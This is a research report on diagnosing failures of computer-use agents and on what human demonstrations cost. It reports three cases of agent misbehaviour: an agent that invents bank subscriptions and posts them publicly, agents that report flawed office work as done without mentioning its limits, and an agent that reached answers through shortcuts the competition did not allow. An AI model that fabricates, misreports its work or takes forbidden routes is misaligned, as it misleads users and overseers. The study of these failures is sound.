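Diagnosing a failed attempt can take a reviewer several minutes, and demonstrating the task takes longer. Some of that work is unnecessary. Researchers who reviewed recorded failures found tasks the agent had actually completed, tasks nobody could complete, and clicks the model had aimed correctly but the software had misplaced. The agent succeeds at many of the other failed tasks when it tries again.

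### Wrong verdicts

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models read every attempt, including its screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 16 attempts (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the judge had rejected the result. In another 7 (4.7%), the task itself was broken. In total, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

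The type of mistake depended on how the benchmark judged success. WebArena's judge often compares text, and it wrongly rejected 5 of 23 attempts. In one, the agent had correctly listed the posts that recommended a single book. AssistantBench uses the live web, where CAPTCHAs and dead search engines made 5 of 23 tasks impossible. One OSWorld task needed the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena's judge checks records in a business database, and the audit found no wrong verdicts among its 24 attempts. These samples are small, but they suggest that developers should check stored records where possible instead of matching an answer's wording.

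Gan, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar error rate in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks in four setups, and the automatic judge recorded 468 failures. Reviewers overturned 47 of these, or 10%, because the screenshots or the state of the site showed that the agent had succeeded. The reviewers did not accept the agent's own claim of success as proof.

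If developers sent all such failures to demonstrators, about one in ten demonstrations would repeat a task the agent had already done. Corrections could do more damage, because a reviewer who believes an attempt failed will look for a mistake in it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, mixed ten successful software repairs with failed ones and asked AI models to mark the first mistake in each. Two of the models marked a mistake in eight of the ten successes. A human annotator, who also did not know the outcomes, marked a mistake in one of the ten.

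Screenshots help AI models catch wrong verdicts. When Dong and colleagues removed them, one of their two models detected 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10. Human reviewers disagree about difficult cases. Among the 104 attempts that both human groups reviewed, one group judged 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%.

Both audits covered only attempts that had been scored as failures, so they can't show how many real failures the judges had passed.

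### Failures that disappear on another try

Retries would recover about 76% of the larger MolmoWeb agent's first-try failures on WebVoyager, but far fewer on Online-Mind2Web. If $s_1$ is the percentage of tasks that an agent completes in one attempt and $s_4$ the percentage that it completes at least once in four, the share of first-try failures that three more attempts would recover is

$$\frac{s_4 - s_1}{100 - s_1}$$

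For Online-Mind2Web, Gupta and colleagues report 35.3 and 60.5, so retries recover $25.2/64.7$, or about 39%.

Both shares are probably somewhat too high, because an AI judge scored the attempts and four attempts give it four chances to pass a bad one. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, an agent that can't do a task will still appear to complete it at least once in four tries 18.5% of the time. Retries on live sites also get past temporary faults unrelated to the agent, such as a page that would not load. The two benchmarks' results differ so much that developers would have to measure the rate on their own tasks.

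Other agents also vary from run to run. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5 attempted each OSWorld task ten times. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so its result varied on roughly 42% of them. Shen and colleagues had a coding agent try to fix each of 150 bugs eight times. It fixed 77 bugs every time and never fixed 28. Those 28 account for about 58% of its failed runs, and the rest came from bugs that it fixed at least once.

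Human demonstrations are more useful for tasks that an agent fails every time than for tasks it sometimes completes. An agent that completes a task one time in four may be able to improve without a human demonstration. Once a reviewer confirms that an attempt succeeded, that attempt can serve as a demonstration, and it contains only actions the agent already knows how to take. Reinforcement learning can also use tasks with mixed results.

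However, retrying also raises the share of broken tasks among the failures that remain. Suppose that 5 of every 100 failures come from tasks nobody can complete, and that retries clear 76 of the 100. Broken tasks then make up 5 of the remaining 24, or about a fifth. A team that sends all 24 to demonstrators would waste a much larger share of the demonstrators' time than if it had sent all 100.

Unclear instructions also cause failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to make the requirements explicit. The table shows the average success rate of a run with the original instructions, the clearer ones, and the original ones plus up to five retries in which the agent was told only that it had failed.

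| Agent | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than the retries did. The researchers could see the judge's code when they rewrote the instructions, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the judge checked for. Even so, a demonstration is a poor way to fix an ambiguous request. In the flight search, "morning" might or might not include a flight at 11:55. If the agent and the judge interpret the word differently, a demonstration only teaches the agent to make the same guess as the judge, while a few more words in the instruction would make the meaning clear.

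### Faults in the site and the software

*BrowserForge* sorts 100 runs of its small web agent by behaviour. In 29 runs, the agent clicked the same point at least four times while the page did not change. In 22, it kept returning to earlier pages. Another 20 ended in prolonged scrolling, 9 met an access wall and 8 ran out of steps. These categories do not establish why a run failed. Only 11 runs ended cleanly, yet the agent's success rate on the same benchmark was 33%. If the sample was typical, about 20 of the runs that looked like failures had passed.

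Repeated clicking is also common in failures that people have checked. It was the main problem in 36 of the 122 genuine failures that Dong and colleagues diagnosed. In one, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". They suggest that a program could flag such runs by detecting repeated actions that don't change the screen. They did not test this, and a slow page could cause false alarms.

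A click loop may be caused by the software that connects the model to the browser. *BrowserForge* instead blames the model and shows it a better action. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent whose every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the top left corner of the page. The model was aiming accurately, but the service that ran it had shrunk each screenshot before the model saw it, and the agent's software treated the model's coordinates as positions on the full-size page. After Han fixed this and some smaller problems, the agent completed 20 of 24 test tasks instead of 8, and the share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%.

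Han found faults at every stage between the model's decision and its next view of the page:

- In reading the model's output, the software typed stray control markers into search boxes. This affected 4.9% of runs.
- In carrying out actions, it never pressed Enter when the model asked for it at the end of a text entry, as happened in 22% of typing actions.
- In reporting the result, it told the model that nothing had changed after a click inside an embedded frame had worked, so the model abandoned the right approach.
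- In showing the page, it left out the options of some drop-down menus, because the browser draws them outside the page. The model clicked one such menu nine times and gave up.

Over four entries in a competition with 100 hidden tasks, the agent's score nearly doubled without any training, from 31.0 to 57.0. All four entries used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fixing the misplaced clicks does not explain the gain, because the first entry already included that fix. Some of the gain came from giving the agent more opportunity to finish. Han estimates that 7 of the first 10 points came from completing more tasks before the time limit, and the last entry allowed 80 steps per task. Each score also comes from a single run on live sites.

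Human demonstrations would not have repaired these faults in the agent's software. The menu works when a person clicks it with a mouse, so the recording would train the model to make a click that it had already chosen. Before they ask for a demonstration, developers can test for this by sending the correct action through the agent's software. If the action fails, the software has a bug.

The site or the answer key can also be at fault. Among the 100 public tasks Han used for development, 16 sites were unreachable from Han's network, and 13 reference answers were out of date or used a different definition. *SearchAuditor* (2026) discarded 431 of 1,674 wrong answers from search agents, about a quarter, before analysing the rest. The reasons included pages that no longer loaded and attempts with several independent errors of similar weight.

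A task may also be achievable only by a route that the agent is not allowed to take. An early version of Han's agent could open any web address, and in a run on 70 tasks, 58% of its correct answers came through shortcuts such as search engines and direct data requests. The competition required answers found through the site's own pages. Someone who demonstrates a failed task may take the same shortcuts unless the developers explain the rules. *BrowserForge* avoids part of this problem by not generating tasks that require registration, a login or payment. Developers who want demonstrations of such tasks must first decide where the agent should stop.

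### Where the failure began

Once a failure has passed these checks, someone has to find its first key error. Gan and colleagues count wrong actions, omissions and unsupported beliefs as errors, but not harmless exploration. In the flight search, for example, scrolling down and back up wastes two steps but does not contribute to the failure.

An agent may make an error long before anyone can see that something is wrong. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied 619 failures by six agents on MyPCBench, whose tasks took about 60 steps on average. They included a task only if the agent had failed it in all three attempts. In over four fifths of the failures, the agent had misread something, planned badly or stopped at the wrong time. These mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the final step.

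In one case, the agent had to list a user's most expensive recurring bank charges and post about them. It left the bank's site at step 14 without opening any of the seven automatic payments. It then invented four subscriptions, saved them in a memo and published them at step 64. A person taking over at step 14 would only have had to open the payments, but one taking over after step 64 would also have had to return to the bank, rewrite the memo and correct a public post.

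Hu and colleagues also measured how the delay affects recovery. They replayed each failure to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error and let the same agent continue. They then trained one of the agents, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, on 8,577 machine-made recoveries that also began 0 to 25 steps after an error.

| Steps since the error | All six agents | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
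|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 0% | 9.7% |
| 15 | 2.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents kept only their last 20 screenshots, so after 25 steps they could no longer see the page where they had gone wrong. That probably explains much of the drop to zero. However, agents also do more damage the longer they continue, and fewer failures lasted long enough to appear in the lower rows.

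For training, a person should take over soon after the agent's first key error, while the agent's input still shows what happened. MolmoWeb's input includes a history of only ten actions, so a takeover 17 steps after a mistake would teach the model to undo something for no visible reason. If a late takeover is unavoidable, the person should first return to a page that shows the problem. In the flight search, they could point out the stop in Chicago on the flight page, then reopen the filters and untick "1 stop".

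The same experiment supports collecting recoveries, which start from an agent's mistakes, as well as clean demonstrations. Training Qwen on clean demonstrations raised its success on ordinary MyPCBench attempts from 9.2% to 13.8% and left its overall recovery rate at 0.35%. Training it on the same amount of text from recoveries raised ordinary success to 24.5% and the recovery rate to 10.3%. No people took part in making the recoveries, so the experiment doesn't measure what a human demonstrator would add.

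A diagnosis alone is sometimes enough for an agent to recover from an error. The three strongest agents recovered from 18.0% of the replayed states without help, 24.3% when told that an error existed, and 36.8% when told its step, application and type. The remaining states are better candidates for a demonstration, because the agent failed even with the full diagnosis.

Two reviewers of the same failure do not always identify the same error. The two *CUADebug* researchers usually chose the same step, but agreement was much lower on the software repairs in the study by Shen and colleagues, where a person and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer for 15 of 30 failures. Hu and colleagues had second annotators check a sample of attempts by three of the agents. The second annotators agreed with the first on whether the task was complete in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, but the study does not report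 agreement on the step at which the error occurred.

Shen and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about first-error labels. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs and measured its chance of success from each. This chance did not fall at 64 of 95 steps that AI judges had labelled as the first mistake. The same was true of 5 of the 10 human labels they tested. Restarting the agent just before a labelled mistake may therefore not improve its chance of success.

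This is a weaker objection to labels used for corrections, because the measurement compares each action with what the agent usually does. If an agent ticks "1 stop" every time it reaches the filters, its chance of success is already zero before it ticks the box, so the measurement shows no drop at the step that needs correcting. The study also used only bugs that the agent fixed in two to six of its eight runs, which are not the ones that most need a human. A better test of a correction is to substitute the right action, let the agent continue several times, and compare its results with runs from the same state without the correction. This requires a site that developers can reset.

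### Sorting failures before asking a person

These findings suggest the following order of checks:

1. Verify the verdict. A reviewer who does not know the judge's decision compares the instruction with the screenshots and the final state. If the agent succeeded, the judge needs fixing.
2. Retry the task three or four times with the same agent, in a test account if the task buys, sends or deletes anything. If an attempt succeeds and a reviewer confirms it, that attempt can become training data.
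3. Rule out site and software faults. Look for access walls, missing pages and repeated actions that changed nothing, then try the intended action through the agent's own software.
4. Check that the task is possible and permitted. Someone should confirm that an allowed route leads to the result, and rewrite the instruction if a careful reader could misunderstand it. If the task is impossible or needs the user's approval, the agent needs an example of stopping and explaining why.
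5. Locate the first key error by working back from the wrong result to the earliest harmful action that the agent never undid. If two reviewers choose different steps, test both where the site allows it.
6. Ask a person for the form of help that fits the error. A single wrong choice needs a step correction, and a takeover just after it if the agent also fails to recover. If the agent's whole approach was wrong, the person should demonstrate the task from the start.

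Reviewers verify a recorded failure before the agent retries the task, because a judge that rejects one correct answer will probably reject the next one too. A team with few reviewers could retry first and review only the tasks that fail every time. Someone should still check a sample of the attempts that pass on a retry, because a lenient judge would otherwise wrongly pass, and so exclude, some of the failures that most need a demonstration.

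## What the loop costs

A person can record a demonstration of a short task for about a dollar, but first finding a failure worth demonstrating and later throwing out bad recordings can raise the cost to several times that. Demonstrations of long professional tasks, on which even the best agents often fail, may cost a hundred dollars or more each.

### Recordings by people

Wang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on annotation for 22,000 recordings, or about 91 cents per recording. The annotators worked part-time for six months and completed roughly ten tasks an hour, so they earned about $9 an hour if all the money went to them. Having a model write the reasoning cost another 60 cents per recording, bringing the total to $1.51.

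Demonstrations of failed tasks would probably cost more. These annotators chose their own tasks because they did not all know the same software, especially professional tools. Developers who need a demonstration of a specific failed task can't offer that choice. The annotator has to understand someone else's request, perhaps watch the failed attempt, and learn a site they may never have used, and six minutes per recording leaves little time for that.

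Recruiting many people does not guarantee many recordings. The 294 workers from Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, were almost half of the annotators but uploaded only about four recordings each, while the 14 people at one annotation company uploaded about 141 each. Teaching someone to use the recorder and follow the rules costs much less per recording if they stay long enough to make many.

### Trajectories by models

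The cheapest machine-made trajectories are very short. For *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) made 3,128 of them for about 4 cents each. Each shows a single skill, such as setting a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell, on one of the synthetic websites the team built. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a short script that operated the page by mouse and keyboard. The team kept the result only if a program confirmed that the goal was unmet before the script ran and met afterwards.

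The 4 cents per trajectory apparently excludes the setup work. Building the 65 websites took six annotators about a month at eight hours a week each, or roughly 190 hours in total. At $9 an hour, that would add about 55 cents to each trajectory, or less if the team generated more trajectories. People also recorded demonstrations of each skill, which a model summarized into guides for the script writer.

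The price of completing a whole task in a browser depends heavily on the model. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had an average score of 98%, but Terra cost $0.17 per attempt and Opus cost $2.90. A developer who wants demonstrations of ordinary office tasks can therefore get them from Terra for less than the $0.60 that Wang and colleagues spent on reasoning alone.

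*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, is a benchmark of 108 long tasks that use desktop programs and copies of web services. In one, the agent has to file a reimbursement claim by matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, while new messages arrive. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

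Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the price of one successful trajectory:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Kimi 2.6 | $6.60 | 4.6% | $143 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |

The weakest models are cheapest per success, but each of the last two rows is based on only five completed tasks. The averages also don't show which tasks those were. A developer who needs a demonstration of one particular task that MiniMax M3 cannot do could pay for a thousand attempts without getting one.

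At an assumed $40 an hour, paying a person to do the median task would cost $64. For long tasks, people can therefore compete with models on price as well as ability.

### From a failure to an accepted demonstration

A team also pays for failures that turn out not to need a demonstration, and for demonstrations that it rejects. Suppose that reviewing a flagged failure costs $r$, a share $g$ of the reviewed failures merits a demonstration, recording one costs $d$, and a share $a$ of the recordings passes the quality check. The team reviews $1/g$ failures to find one worth demonstrating and makes $1/a$ recordings to get one that passes, so the cost of an accepted demonstration is

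$$\frac{r/g + d}{a}$$

For a worked example, assume that everyone earns $12 an hour. Five minutes of review costs $1, and half an hour for the demonstration costs $6. If half of the failures merit a demonstration and 80% of recordings pass, the cost is

$$\frac{1/0.5 + 6}{0.8} = \$10$$

The formula assumes that after a rejected recording, the team starts again with a new failure. If someone records the same task again instead, the team doesn't pay for another review, and the cost is $r/g + d/a$, or $9.50.

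The next table keeps $r$ at $1 and $a$ at 0.8. The first column uses $1.50, rounded from the $1.51 that Wang and colleagues paid for a recording with reasoning, and the last uses the $64 estimate for a long task.

| Share of failures worth demonstrating | $d$ = $1.50 | $d$ = $6 | $d$ = $64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.38 | $10.00 | $82.50 |
| 0.2 | $8.13 | $13.75 | $86.25 |
| 0.05 | $26.88 | $32.50 | $105.00 |

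For short tasks, the cost depends most on the share of failures worth demonstrating. A team that pays $1.50 per recording would save little by negotiating a lower rate, but it could halve its costs by sending reviewers failures that are more likely to be worth demonstrating. For long tasks, recording is the main expense, and the cheapest improvement is to record less of the task.

A share between 0.2 and 0.5 is plausible for older agents. This range follows from the audits if about one flagged failure in seven is a wrong verdict or a broken task, and retries would recover between 39% and 76% of the rest. The assumption that 80% of recordings pass is harder to check. Wang and colleagues had 24,095 accepted uploads before verification and published 22,625 recordings, which suggests that about 94% passed the last check, but "accepted" implies that some uploads had already been rejected.

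### Why the price rises as agents improve

To find one failure, a team needs two attempts on average if the agent fails half the time, and 50 if it fails 2% of the time. At the prices of the office tasks, 50 attempts cost $8.50 with Terra and $145 with Opus 5.5. A company whose users supply the attempts avoids this expense, but it still has to notice the failures, which the agents usually don't report. Among 400 finished office attempts that lost points, Artificial Analysis found 349 in which the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

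Flagged failures are also more likely to be false alarms when the agent rarely fails. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but wrongly rejects 2% of successes. In 1,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds half the time, it flags 500 real failures and 10 false ones. If the agent succeeds 98% of the time, the same judge flags 20 real failures and about 20 false ones, so about half of the reviewers' time goes to attempts that succeeded.

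The tasks that agents still fail are often the longer ones. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. So the tasks for which a team has no machine-made demonstration are also the most expensive to have a person demonstrate.

Reviewing gets more expensive too. Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps per task on average, acting once per step. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each would need about 26 minutes, which costs $18 at $40 an hour. If half of these failures merit a demonstration and 80% of the recordings pass, an accepted demonstration costs

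$$\frac{18/0.5 + 64}{0.8} = \$125$$

Even that may be too low, because more can go wrong in a long recording. If a six-minute recording passes 94% of the time and every further six minutes carries the same risk, a 96-minute recording passes only about 37% of the time, and the cost rises to about $270. Repairing the faulty steps, as Tencent does with its human recordings, would avoid much of this increase.

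Long tasks also change whether it is better to retry or review a failure first. Three retries of an office task cost 51 cents with Terra, so it makes sense to retry before asking for a review. Three retries of an *OSWorld 2.0* task with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $217, far more than the $18 review. In that case, a reviewer should diagnose the failure first, and the team should retry only if the reviewer finds no clear cause.

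Recording only part of a long task could save a lot of money. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit, so it had usually done much of the work. If a person could take over and do the remaining half, the recording would cost $32 instead of $64, and the accepted demonstration $85 instead of $125. This works only if the earlier half is sound, quick to understand and still available. Most of the saving disappears if the person has to watch the attempt to know when to take over. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on this benchmark, and watching for that long costs about $27.

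Newer agents can already complete some of the tasks that earlier agents failed. As of early December 2026, the highest completion rate on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard was 44.33%, for Claude Opus 5. The leaderboard also lists the same model at the same effort setting with a score of 31.43%, with no explanation for the difference. According to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev, the tasks and grading changed between the June and August releases, and some companies report results on a subset or on modified tasks. The exact improvement since June is therefore uncertain, but even the lower score is well above 20.6%.

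Machine-made successes may also be getting cheaper. Steel.dev lists an agent from Simular that completes 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per success. That is about a sixth of the price with Opus 4.8, although Simular measured its own agent and may have used a different release. People's wages will not fall that fast, so human demonstrations should be the cheaper choice for fewer and fewer tasks.

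Some of the remaining failures are still quick to demonstrate. In the office benchmark, the leading models lost most of their points on two tasks in which they had to follow a drawn line. A person could probably do this in a few minutes. But the recording would show only what the person typed, and the hard part is seeing where the line goes, so the agent might learn little from it.

### Finding someone who can do the task

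The $9 an hour paid for general computer skills. Wang and colleagues note that their annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script. Only 12.9% of their tasks involved professional knowledge, by a model's estimate.

A team looking for demonstrators would have to choose between training its own people and paying specialists. The same choice arose in designing the tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*, which include visa applications, insurance claims and the reconstruction of parts in engineering software. A small group of trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks, after learning each field from tutorials, manuals and experiments with the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were expensive to scale. Questionnaires were quick to send out, but respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely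 answered follow-up questions.

Obscure websites are difficult for a different reason. In *Towards Internet Scale Training for Agents*, workers completed 54% of the tasks that annotators had written for 100 websites, and 40% of those on the less popular sites. The annotators often did not know what those sites could do. If an agent fails on a supplier's ordering portal, the best demonstrator may be the employee who orders from it every week, and the company loses the other work that person would have done in that time.

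### Private accounts and real purchases

Demonstrations recorded in real accounts are useful but expensive. If the failed task is to find an unfamiliar charge on a bank statement, a ban on private information like the one Wang and colleagues applied would exclude every recording from a real account, regardless of quality, and $a$ in the formula would be zero.

Invented accounts protect privacy, but someone has to create them. For *OSWorld 2.0*, annotators made up records where privacy required it, and kept names, dates, amounts and message histories consistent across email, banking and earlier forms. If a receipt and a payment disagreed, the agent could not match them, and the demonstration would be useless.

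A demonstration can also have unwanted consequences. If the agent failed to book the $184 flight to Denver, the person demonstrating the task has to buy a ticket. If 80% of recordings pass, ten accepted demonstrations require 12.5 bookings on average, or $2,300 before refunds. Stopping at the payment page costs nothing, and may be the right ending if the agent is supposed to hand over there. For a task such as cancelling a contract, however, stopping early leaves out the confirmation page, where the agent may have gone wrong.

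Copies of websites reduce both costs, and coding agents have made them cheaper to build. Pham-Dinh's annotators spent 190 hours on 65 synthetic sites, or about three hours per site, not counting the researchers' own reviewing or the cost of the coding agent. Those sites only have to resemble real ones, so a faithful copy of a particular airline's booking system would take longer.

### Recordings that go out of date

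Recorded demonstrations can stop working when websites change. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had a human demonstration for each of 369 tasks, but only 183, about half, still worked on the current versions of the sites and passed the task's check. They used those 183 to test their automatic graders. Some of the others may have failed the check for reasons unrelated to site changes, but the researchers also controlled these sites, which developers who record on other companies' sites do not.

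If only half of the accepted demonstrations remain usable, the cost of each usable one doubles, from $10 to $20 in the worked example. Changes to a website affect written skills more than training examples. A written skill that tells the agent to open a menu that no longer exists is worse than no skill at all. In a training example, the old screenshot and the click still match, so the agent can still learn from it that a "Nonstop" box filters flights, even after the airline has moved the box.

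A demonstration also loses its value when a new model can do the task without it. Suppose a team spends $125 each on demonstrations of long tasks in June, and by December can buy a model that completes a third of those tasks unaided. The demonstrations of that third were useful for six months, if the team retrained its agent promptly. This favours small batches, quick retraining, and spending on knowledge that a better model would still lack, such as a company's own rules.

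### The gain per dollar

These costs are justified if the retrained agent improves enough. Judging that requires knowing how much success on new tasks increases for each dollar spent on human demonstrations of failed tasks. None of the web agent experiments described so far measured this. Wang and colleagues give a price, but for tasks that no agent had failed.

The machine-made trajectories in *Back to Basics* cost about $125 in total, and training on them raised a small model's success at single skills by 24.9 percentage points on 13 websites it had not seen. The improvement did not carry over directly to whole tasks. When the researchers added a planner that divided each task into skills, success on whole tasks rose by 19.4 points on unseen sites in the same collection and by 9.3 to 20.0 points on three outside benchmarks. These gains depend partly on the planner and on the human work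 behind the websites, for which no cost is given. The study did not compare these results with spending the same sum on human demonstrations.

A developer who hasn't measured the gain from retraining can still calculate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose a team buys 1,000 demonstrations at $10 each, and the retrained agent handles a million tasks before the next version replaces it. If its success rate rises by one percentage point, it completes 10,000 more tasks, at a cost of $1 each. With demonstrations at $125, each additional success costs $12.50. If the agent handles only 10,000 tasks, the same gain yields 100 more successes, which cost $100 each with the $10 demonstrations and $1,250 each with the $125 ones. Demonstrations of specialised failures are often expensive and relevant to few users, so a company may find it much easier to justify buying demonstrations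 of a common checkout problem than of a rare customs form.

To measure the gain itself, a team would have to log the hours spent on reviewing, recording and checking, then compare the retrained agent with one trained on machine-made trajectories that cost the same amount. The logs would also provide real values for $g$ and $a$ to replace those assumed in the examples here. Annotators' timesheets and quality-check results already contain most of this information, so recording it would add little to the cost of the loop.
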